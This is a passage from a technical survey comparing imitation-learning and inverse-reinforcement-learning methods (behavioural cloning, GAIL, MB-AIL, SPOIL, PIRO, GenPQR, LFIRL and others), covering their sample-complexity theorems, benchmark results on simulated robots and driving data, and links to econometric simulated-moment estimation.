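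Foster and colleagues' theorem also covers classes that include random policies, provided that the clone trains on the usual log loss, $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. With $n$ recordings and probability $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the clone and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in its class. For a million policies and 95% confidence, about 2,800 recordings keep the loss below 5% of $R$, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$, the same rate as for matching.

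The result depends on behavioural cloning learning one policy for the whole task, as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate policy for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the quadratic penalty returns. The policy class must also contain the expert's policy. Otherwise, the length of the task can again multiply the error, depending on how one measures the mismatch between the class and the expert.

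Stochastic experts are harder to imitate than deterministic ones. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss in total reward can grow with the square of the horizon, $H^2$, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the expert can't improve on cloning in general. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts in which every method loses at least a constant times $H/n$, although a single mistake loses at most 1. The dynamics are the same for both experts and the learner may know them, so practice against a critic would not help either. But this is a worst-case result. In another of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few questions,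 while behavioural cloning has to learn the complicated rule.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of two tasks, a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. The clones' losses did not grow with length in these tasks, but they did in a third, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, where the expert's network had to become more complex as the sequences got longer. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the experiments met the theorem's main condition by design. That condition is not guaranteed to hold when the expert is a human driver.

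### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A policy depends on both what the expert wants and how the environment responds. Adversarial imitation can use demonstrations to learn what the expert wants and interaction to learn how the environment responds, while behavioural cloning has to learn both from demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called MB-AIL.

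In each round, MB-AIL runs the current policy and adds the run to its data. A critic updates the reward to favour the expert over the policies tried so far. The algorithm then keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return. If the prediction is wrong, running the policy produces data that help to rule out the model. The final learner picks one of the policies tried during training at random for each run.

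The table compares how many demonstrations MB-AIL and cloning need, using Foster and colleagues' results for cloning. $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss when the total reward per run is at most 1, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rewards in the critic's class, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total reward across runs. The formulas omit constants and smaller terms.

| Expert | Dynamics | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
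|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon$ | $\ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\epsilon$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon$ | $\sigma^2\ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Random | Deterministic | $\sigma^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Random | Random | $\sigma^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |

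In three of the four cases, the comparison depends only on which class is simpler. The exception is a deterministic expert in a random environment. On a windy road, for example, a clone can learn what to do at the edge from one drive in which the expert turns back from it. A critic compares averages, so it needs many drives to estimate how often the wind pushes the expert's car to the edge.

Either method can need fewer demonstrations in this case. For example, if we treat the formulas as exact counts, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\ln|\mathcal{R}| = 10$, adversarial imitation needs $0.1\times 10/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ demonstrations.

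| Policy class | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Fewer demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert = 1{,}000$ | 100,000 | 10,000 | Adversarial imitation |
| Simple, $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert = 10$ | 1,000 | 10,000 | Cloning |

Cloning and adversarial imitation need the same number of demonstrations at $\ln|\Pi| = 100$. A stricter target favours cloning, because halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of demonstrations for cloning but quadruples it for adversarial imitation. These counts leave out adversarial imitation's practice runs, whose number grows with the complexity of the environment. If the reward class has only one member, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations.

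Li and colleagues tested MB-AIL on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method that does not learn a model of the environment.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

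All three adversarial methods beat cloning on every task. MB-AIL needed about 60,000 to 120,000 steps of practice, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL. On Humanoid, MB-AIL improved on GAIL by much more than GAIL improved on cloning, so the learned model seems to matter at least as much as the critic. GAIL matched its expert on Humanoid in the 2016 experiments after 75 million steps, so its low score here may reflect less practice.

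To test whether rewards are simpler than policies, Li and colleagues shrank the reward and policy networks in turn. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the walker's score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Foster and colleagues' walking expert had only 64 units per layer. A policy network with 256 is therefore probably large enough to represent a good walker, and may just have been harder to train within MB-AIL.

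### Continuous actions

The argument about faulty runs fails when actions are continuous, because even a 0.001-degree difference in steering counts as a departure from the expert, so every run contains one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that no amount of data fixes this. From $n$ noiseless examples of a smooth function of one variable, a learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$, but its predictions can still be expected to differ from the function at essentially every new point.

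The small errors matter if they grow. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane halves at every step if nobody steers. At distance $x$, the expert also steers the car back by $0.6x$, which takes it to $0.5x - 0.6x = -0.1x$. If the steering were reversed, the same policy would take the car to $0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x$. An error of one centimetre would then exceed a metre after 50 steps, even though the car would still return to the centre if nobody steered.

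Simchowitz and colleagues build their proof on pairs of systems like these. Each expert steadies its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would fail to imitate the expert. Their theorem concerns "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the state and are either deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere. For any method that returns such a policy without further practice, there are tasks where the error in use is at least proportional to

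$$1.05^H \times \text{the achievable error on the expert's states},$$

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The experts in these tasks are themselves smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially. The theorem covers cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any inverse reinforcement learning that uses only recordings. A critic alone is therefore no protection.

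Practice is outside the theorem's scope, and in the steering example a single attempt would reveal the wiring. But a bound on methods without practice doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will succeed, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify cheaper ways out:

- **Action chunking.** The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. In a stable system, earlier errors can shrink in the meantime.
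- **Diffusion policies.** These use a diffusion model to generate actions, and their randomness can vary with the state. Random policies that respond smoothly to the state still face a milder version of the bound.
- **Varied demonstrations.** If the expert keeps the system stable and its recordings spread out enough around the usual path, plain cloning works. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose.
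- **Known dynamics.** A designer can then restrict the search to policies that keep the system stable, though this search may be slow.

In a simulation of a difficult system, plain behavioural cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time. But applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

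If the system is unstable by itself, like a pole balanced on end, none of the changes to the policy is enough in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow exponentially for every method that uses only recordings. But in Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, which also has continuous actions and falls over easily, the clones' losses did not grow with the length of the task.

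### Gaps that practice cannot fill

Practice shows the learner how the environment responds, but not what the expert would do in situations missing from the recordings. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that this gap can make imitation fail in two-player games. Their experts play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The learner imitates both players, and its score is how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the copies.

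An opponent can exploit a copy of expert players by steering the game into positions the experts never reach. If two chess experts always open with the same moves, for example, their games contain no replies to an unusual opening. A copy can reproduce the recorded games perfectly and still lose to an opponent who opens differently. Freihaut and colleagues show that in some games, no method that relies on recordings can prevent this exploitation, even with unlimited recordings and complete knowledge of the game's dynamics. A critic that compares the learner with the recorded games has no expert moves to compare against in the missing positions.

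Asking the experts what they would do in those positions solves the problem. One of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms does this by sending an opponent to the places where the learner is most uncertain and querying the experts there. The number of queries in its guarantee grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving the acceptable gap $\epsilon$ multiplies that number by 256.

### Head-to-head tests

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) tested the main methods of the time on one precise task. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a part with four holes and fit it over four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. The expert was a hand-written controller. The action chunking transformer (ACT) and the diffusion policy both learned from recordings alone and predicted several actions at a time. The table gives average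 scores over ten training runs, on a scale where the expert scores 0.40.

| Method | No noise, 50 demonstrations | No noise, 200 | High noise, 50 | High noise, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.36 | 0.43 | −2.43 | −0.55 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ACT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Drolet and colleagues found that, without noise, plain cloning matched GAIL once it had enough demonstrations. When they added noise to the robot's observations and actions, plain cloning failed and GAIL did not, as the classical argument predicts. With 200 demonstrations at the lower of two noise levels, plain cloning scored −0.05 and GAIL scored 0.44. But ACT and the diffusion policy handled noise as well as GAIL did, without interacting with the environment during training. Plain cloning also improved under noise when it received several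 past observations and predicted several actions. DAgger scored 0.42 without noise and 0.39 at both noise levels.

Every score is the best of ten checks during training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. GAIL did poorly in a separate test, in which the researchers moved each method's settings by up to 15% from their best values. Its average score fell to −1.35, while the other methods scored between 0.25 and 0.35. A training limit of about two days contributed to GAIL's poor result.

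*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on recordings of real traffic at city intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's next 20 positions. Two were trained by behavioural cloning and had different architectures. The third combined the usual cloning loss with a discriminator that classified paths as the driver's or the model's.

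All three predicted the driver's path about equally well, with average errors below 0.08 metres. The discriminator also gave no consistent protection against attacks that slightly altered the input numbers to cause the largest possible error. Under the stronger attack, the final predicted position could be up to about eight metres off. The adversarial model never practised driving, so the study tested only what a discriminator adds to a clone's training on recordings, not whether practice helps a car recover from its own mistakes.

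### What practice costs

In the peg task without noise, GAIL with 50 demonstrations scored the same as plain cloning with 200. It used 128,000 practice runs per policy, or about 850 for each demonstration saved. That could be worthwhile if simulations are easy to run and demonstrations are hard to get, as when the expert is a surgeon or a test pilot. It was not worthwhile here, because ACT reached the same score with 50 demonstrations and no practice. MB-AIL's results suggest that a learned model can allow far fewer practice runs, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with ACT or a diffusion policy.

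Tuning GAIL takes more work than tuning a behavioural clone. To try a new setting, a designer has to repeat the policy's practice in the environment as well as its training, and because GAIL is sensitive to its settings, the designer has to try more of them. A clone trains in hours or less, and the designer can check its predictions on held-out recordings before running it. However, a clone can predict well and still drift in use, so the finished policy needs a trial in the environment with either method.

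The two methods differ in safety because they run those trials at different times. Adversarial training runs poor policies thousands of times before it produces a good one, which is harmless in a simulator but hardly possible on a public road. DAgger has the same problem whenever the learner drives. Mohan and colleagues ran their trained models live in a test car but kept the predictions disconnected from its controls. Training in a simulator avoids the danger but exposes the learner to the simulator's errors, which a clone trained on real recordings never encounters.

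## Estimating a reward without an adversarial game

Economists were fitting simulators to data long before adversarial networks existed. A model of household saving can generate artificial households even when there is no usable formula for the probability it assigns to a real household's history. Without that formula, researchers can't use maximum likelihood. They can instead use the simulated method of moments, which *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) traces to Pakes and Pollard (1989). They choose some moments, such as average wealth at each age, simulate data with trial parameters, and adjust the parameters until the simulated averages agree with the real ones.

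Simulated moments can rarely all match the real ones, so the method minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps, $d^\top W d$, where $d$ lists the differences between real and simulated averages and $W$ is a matrix of weights. In large samples, the estimate is most precise when $W = \Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the moments' covariance matrix. If the moments are uncorrelated, this choice divides each squared gap by that moment's variance, so noisy moments count for less.

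### What a classifier adds

Suppose the real data and the simulator's output both follow bell curves with mean 0, but the real data have variance 1 and the simulator's output has variance 4. A researcher who compares only the means finds no gap. Comparing the averages of $x^2$ would show a gap of 3, but the researcher has to think of including $x^2$.

A classifier that separates real values from simulated ones has the ideal log odds

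$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \ln 2 - \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8} = 0.69 - 0.375x^2.$$

The formula contains $x^2$ and no term in $x$, so training the classifier identifies the second moment as the informative one. As the simulator improves, the coefficient of $x^2$ moves toward zero, reaching −0.25 when the simulated variance is 2 and zero when it is 1. However, the classifier must be able to represent $x^2$, because a logistic classifier whose only input is $x$ does no better than guessing here.

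Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, made this connection exact. They choose the simulator's parameters to minimise the accuracy of the best classifier. If the classifier is logistic, they prove that the result is equivalent in large samples to matching the averages of its inputs with the best weights. An approximation shows why. When real and simulated data are already similar, the best logistic classifier's coefficients are about $\Sigma^{-1}d$, and its objective is about

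$$-2\ln 2 + \tfrac14\,d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d.$$

The simulated method of moments minimises this quantity. The designer still lists the candidate moments, and the classifier sets their weights. A neural network can also construct moments the designer did not list.

The estimator can approach the precision of maximum likelihood without a formula for the likelihood if the simulator can reproduce the real distribution and the classifier can closely approximate the true density ratio. For $n$ real and $m$ simulated observations, its variance is then $1+n/m$ times that of maximum likelihood. Kaji and colleagues tested this by estimating the centre of a distribution from 300 real and 300 simulated values. The theoretical standard errors are 0.10 for maximum likelihood and 0.14 for their method, and the results of 500 trials were close to both. If the simulator cannot reproduce the real distribution,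 the estimator approaches the parameters that minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated distributions.

The large-sample equivalence does not fully hold in small samples. With 200 real and 200 simulated values and 11 moments ($x, x^2, \ldots, x^{11}$), the simulated method of moments had a standard error eight times that of maximum likelihood. A logistic classifier with the same 11 inputs had a standard error three times that of maximum likelihood. With seven moments, the classifier's estimates were about as precise as those from maximum likelihood.

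This is still a minimax problem, but it avoids the cycling described earlier because the researchers find the best classifier for each trial value of the parameters. They also reuse the same random draws, so the simulated data change smoothly with the parameters. The search is then an ordinary minimisation. In imitation learning, a policy network may have thousands of parameters, and every change to it requires new practice runs, so training a classifier to completion each time usually takes too much computation. The methods below are meant to avoid the game with less computation.

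### Replacing the critic with a formula

Some critics have a best choice that takes no training to find. As explained earlier, Abbeel and Ng's critic puts its weights in the direction of the gap between the expert's and learner's feature averages. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use the same formula with features that a neural network learns during training. The method, successor feature matching (SFM), repeats these steps:

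1. Run the current policy and store the states it visits.
2. Compute the expert's discounted feature totals from the recordings.
3. Train a network to predict the learner's successor features $\psi(s,a)$, which are the discounted feature totals it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
4. Subtract the learner's overall totals from the expert's to get the weights $w$.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher value of $\psi(s,a)\cdot w$.
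6. Improve the features by training them on a separate task, such as predicting the next state.

The product $\psi(s,a)\cdot w$ is the learner's expected return under the reward with weights $w$, so the method needs no separate value network.

In the $xy$ game from the section on instability, simultaneous gradient steps drove both players away from the solution. If the critic sets its penalty $y$ equal to the learner's distance $x$ at every step, a step size of 0.1 gives $x \leftarrow 0.9x$, and the distance shrinks toward zero. SFM only approximates this, because its features keep changing and its estimate of $\psi$ lags behind the policy.

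Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks, with one expert demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions. Its average return, scaled between a random policy and the expert, was 16% above that of its competitors, which included three adversarial methods that also used only states. Two of these used gradient penalties, a falling learning rate and optimistic updates for stability, while SFM used no gradient penalty. When the researchers switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, SFM scored almost the same and the adversarial methods did worse. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so survival bias cannot explain the results.

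Features trained to predict the next state did best, while random features worked on the four-legged robot but not on the other bodies. Matching features guarantees a good return only if some weighting of them gives the true reward, and the training does not ensure this. SFM also leaves no reward to reuse, since the weights shrink to zero as the learner's feature totals approach the expert's.

### One function for both reward and policy

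Inverse soft Q-learning, introduced in *IQ-Learn* (2021), removes the separate reward network. In the maximum-entropy model, the action values $Q(s,a)$ determine the state values $V(s)$, the policy and the reward:

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The last formula, the inverse soft Bellman operator, turns a value function back into a reward, so the algorithm searches only over $Q$. It maximises the expert's discounted sum of implied rewards minus the average of $V$ over starting states.

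This objective is closer to behavioural cloning than it looks. When the implied rewards are summed along the expert's runs, the values of successive states cancel, leaving the discounted sum of $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ for the expert's actions, which is the likelihood that cloning maximises. The two methods differ because this objective also regularises the implied reward. That reward depends on the value of the next state, so regularising it links neighbouring states and brings the dynamics into the estimate.

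The reward still has the shaping ambiguity described earlier. In the two-button example, the same $Q$ at the buttons can come from a reward for pressing $a$ or from a reward in the goal room, and only the goal-room reward still works after the wires are swapped.

IQ-Learn needs the expert's actions. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, it did substantially worse than SFM despite having them.

### When recordings are enough

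Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, analyse a closely related objective. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $Q$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\Bigl[Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')\Bigr],$$

the average amount by which $Q$ rates the expert's action above the learner's choices in the same state. If $Q$ happens to be the learner's own true value function, this equals the learner's loss in return per step compared with the expert. The true function is unknown, so the method guards against every function in a class. The resulting algorithm, saddle-point offline imitation learning (SPOIL), alternates between two updates:

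1. Choose the $Q$ in the class with the largest average difference on the recordings.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.

At the end, SPOIL picks one of its policies at random. It is still a game between a learner and a critic, but it uses only recorded states and actions, so no round requires running a policy in the environment. If $Q$ is a weighted sum of known features, a formula again gives the critic's best choice.

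Without its regularisation, IQ-Learn has the same objective as SPOIL but solves the problem in the opposite order, working out the best policy for each $Q$ and then optimising over $Q$. Moulin and colleagues point out that the resulting function has sharp corners, which is why IQ-Learn depends heavily on regularisation. SPOIL finds the best $Q$ for each policy and changes the policy gradually, which allows a proof that its loss stays small.

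The main theorem assumes that every policy's value function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The number of recorded state-action pairs SPOIL needs then grows roughly as $d/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss per step. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the expert's policy is, whereas cloning needs more data when its policy class is more complicated. With more general value functions, SPOIL's guarantee is weaker, and the number grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. SPOIL should therefore do better when the environment is simple and the expert's policy is complicated. Moulin and colleagues expect cloning to do better in the opposite case, which they call "not unusual".

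An experiment illustrated the favourable case with a random environment that had 500 states and 1,000 actions but only seven features. One expert had a policy with seven parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to behave like the first. SPOIL imitated both well. Cloning did much worse on the second, although its policy class contained that expert. Cloning with the seven-parameter class might have avoided much of this shortfall, since the two experts behaved so similarly, but a designer would have to know about the similarity in advance.

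A neural-network version of SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning on three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft). The theorems do not cover this version because it replaces the exact updates with approximate ones. The tests did not include GAIL or AIRL.

### Small changes to an explicit reward

Other methods keep a reward network but treat the policy as a consequence of the reward instead of as an opponent. For a reward $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, let $\pi_\theta$ be the best policy in the maximum-entropy model. Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the $\theta$ under which $\pi_\theta$ makes the expert's actions most probable. Up to a constant, the log likelihood equals

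$$\ell(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_\theta, r_\theta),$$

where the returns now include the randomness bonus. To increase it, one raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers it where the learner goes more often. An adversarial critic moves in the same direction. The difference is that reward and policy now share one objective, so a designer can ask whether each update improved it.

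Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, try to guarantee that updating the reward does not lower the likelihood $\ell(\theta)$. In their theory, they approximate $\ell(\theta)$ by holding the old policy fixed, then subtract a penalty $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in reward for any state-action pair. They prove that the result never exceeds the true $\ell(\theta)$, so maximising it cannot lower the likelihood, provided that the number of actions is finite and the policy is exactly optimal for each reward.

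However, the guarantee has little practical use. Changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the approximation by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. With four actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula for $C$ gives about 281,000. The penalty outweighs any possible gain, so the optimal update under the rule is to leave the reward unchanged. This holds for any number of actions and any discount factor.

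Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), drops this constant. It trains the policy for a few rounds on the current reward, then takes several gradient steps on the reward, with a penalty for moving far from the old one. The penalty grows for the next round if the reward changed more than a target amount, and shrinks if it changed much less. Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with earlier methods using one expert demonstration per task. In the table, DAC is discriminator-actor-critic, the version of GAIL with absorbing states, and ML-IRL is maximum-likelihood IRL without the guarded updates.

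| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 924 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 76 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | −3 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,322 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 9,645 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

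ML-IRL comes close to the expert on all five tasks, so the guarded updates account for only a small part of PIRO's lead over adversarial methods. They seem to matter more in mazes that a four-legged robot must cross. In the smallest maze, PIRO scored 25.7, ML-IRL 4.2 and the best adversarial method 11.9, while the expert scored 35.6. The adversarial results look low. For instance, AIRL and DAC barely moved the walker. Both kept most of their original settings, which may not suit a single demonstration.

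PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. PIRO's reward network is separate from the dynamics, so its reward can depend only on the state. Under the conditions in AIRL's theorem, this removes much of the ambiguity in the reward. In a simulated Moon landing, a policy trained on PIRO's reward still mostly worked after the researchers added wind, but they show only selected landings.

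### Classification followed by regression

A recovered reward is most useful when conditions are about to change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated people's preferences about cars under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under different taxes. A reward that only reproduces past choices is not enough for such predictions.

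Economists and machine-learning researchers fit the same model to recorded choices, but they start from different assumptions. Economists assume that people always choose the best option but receive small private shocks to their preferences, whereas the maximum-entropy model used in machine learning gives agents a bonus for randomness. Kang proves that the two assumptions produce identical behaviour if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, so recorded choices can't be used to tell which assumption is right.

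*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this model to recover rewards without a loop. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the fact that $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is itself a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. All other explanations differ from it by a shaping term, and the designer selects one by supplying outside knowledge. This takes the form of a known average reward $g(s)$ in each state, under some chosen distribution over actions $\mu(a\mid s)$. If $\mu$ always picks the same action, that action is the economists' anchor. The method has three steps:

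1. **Classification.** Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. The logarithm of its output is $\hat u(s,a)$.
2. **Regression.** Find the function $Q$ that satisfies $Q(s,a) = \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')Q(s',a')\bigr]$. One can do this by starting with $Q = 0$ and repeatedly fitting a regression to the right-hand side.
3. **Reward.** Subtract from $Q(s,a)$ its average over $\mu$ in that state, and add $g(s)$.

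A variant of the two-button example shows how the anchor helps. In each room, the expert now chooses between taking what is there and passing, which is known to be worth 0. Taking is worth 1 in the goal room and 0 in the empty room. An expert in the maximum-entropy model passes 27% of the time in the goal room and 50% in the empty one. The value of each room is the negative logarithm of its passing probability, which gives 1.31 for the goal room and 0.69 for the empty one. At the buttons, the expert presses $a$ 65% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of 0.62 between the buttons. The rooms differ in value by the same amount, so if button $b$ is known to carry no reward, button $a$ carries none either. This reward would still be correct if the wires were swapped.

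GenPQR works with random dynamics and needs no simulator, only recorded states, actions and next states. If the supplied average is wrong, the reward will be wrong too, and the mistake can't be detected from the expert's choices. The method also does badly with experts who almost always choose the same action in a given state, since it needs the logarithms of small probabilities. Comparing two policies in the original environment doesn't require GenPQR, because using $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$ as the reward gives the correct difference in value.

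The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a fixed anchor action. Both methods started from the same policy, estimated by AIRL, so the tests do not show whether GenPQR's rewards are better than AIRL's. The task was synthetic, and the anchor action's true reward was zero.

| Recorded runs | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR's squared error | GenPQR's squared error |
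|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR gains most when the anchor is rare, because its regression uses data from every action. In another test, the researchers replaced the anchor with 5,000 extra runs that recorded outcomes but not actions. Using these runs to estimate the average reward in each state lowered the error from 0.44 to 0.21. Medical records with outcomes under standard care could serve a similar purpose.

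### Reading values from a diffusion policy

For continuous actions, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, starting with a diffusion policy cloned from the expert. By learning to remove noise from actions, the policy learns the slope of $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action, which shows how to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. In the maximum-entropy model, this is also the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, up to a known scale and correction.

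If the expert's steering angle in some state follows a bell curve centred on 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the slope at 3 degrees is −1. Adding up the slopes gives $Q = -\tfrac12(a-2)^2$ plus an unknown number for that state. Loop-free IRL (LFIRL) handles this in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a network for $Q$ whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy and which rates expert actions above slightly altered ones. Fit $V$ to it by regression.
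2. Choose the unknown number for each state so that the implied rewards stay small and $Q$ is zero once a task has ended.
3. Compute $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ for each recorded step and train the reward network to predict it.

The second stage resolves the shaping ambiguity by choosing small rewards. This choice is a convention, not evidence about what the expert wanted, so the reward may fail under new dynamics. Chen and colleagues trained and tested new policies only in the original environments.

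They compared the learned rewards with the true ones on mazes, kitchen tasks, a hand holding a pen and a block-pushing task. The table gives average correlations over six tasks. DIFO and DRAIL are adversarial methods that use diffusion models as critics.

| Method | Correlation with true reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 |
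| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |

LFIRL also trained 1.7 to 3.2 times faster than the next fastest method on each task, including the time for the diffusion policy. But it outputs a reward, so anyone who wants a policy better than the cloned one must run reinforcement learning afterwards. The comparison leaves out PIRO, although the two papers share several authors. LFIRL requires a second set of recordings from a known reference policy, and its results were worse with a half or a quarter of the expert demonstrations.

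### Requirements and weaknesses

| Method | What it needs | What it recovers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moments | A simulator and a list of averages | The simulator's parameters | Blind to differences outside the list; imprecise when the list is long |
| Kaji and colleagues' estimator | A simulator and a rich classifier | The simulator's parameters | Trains a classifier for every trial value |
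| SFM | Practice; the expert's states | A policy | The learned features may not capture the true reward |
| IQ-Learn | The expert's actions | A policy and one of many possible rewards | Depends on regularisation; the reward is tied to the dynamics |
| SPOIL | The expert's actions; a class containing every policy's value function | A policy | Cloning is better when the policy is simpler than the environment |
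| PIRO | Practice; the expert's actions, unless the reward depends only on states | A reward and a policy | Slow iterations; the guarantee does not cover the practical version |
| GenPQR | Recorded transitions; a known average reward in each state | The true reward, if the supplied average is right | Errors in that average go undetected; rare actions are a problem |
| LFIRL | Many demonstrations; recordings from a reference policy | One of many possible rewards | Needs separate training for a policy; untested under new dynamics |
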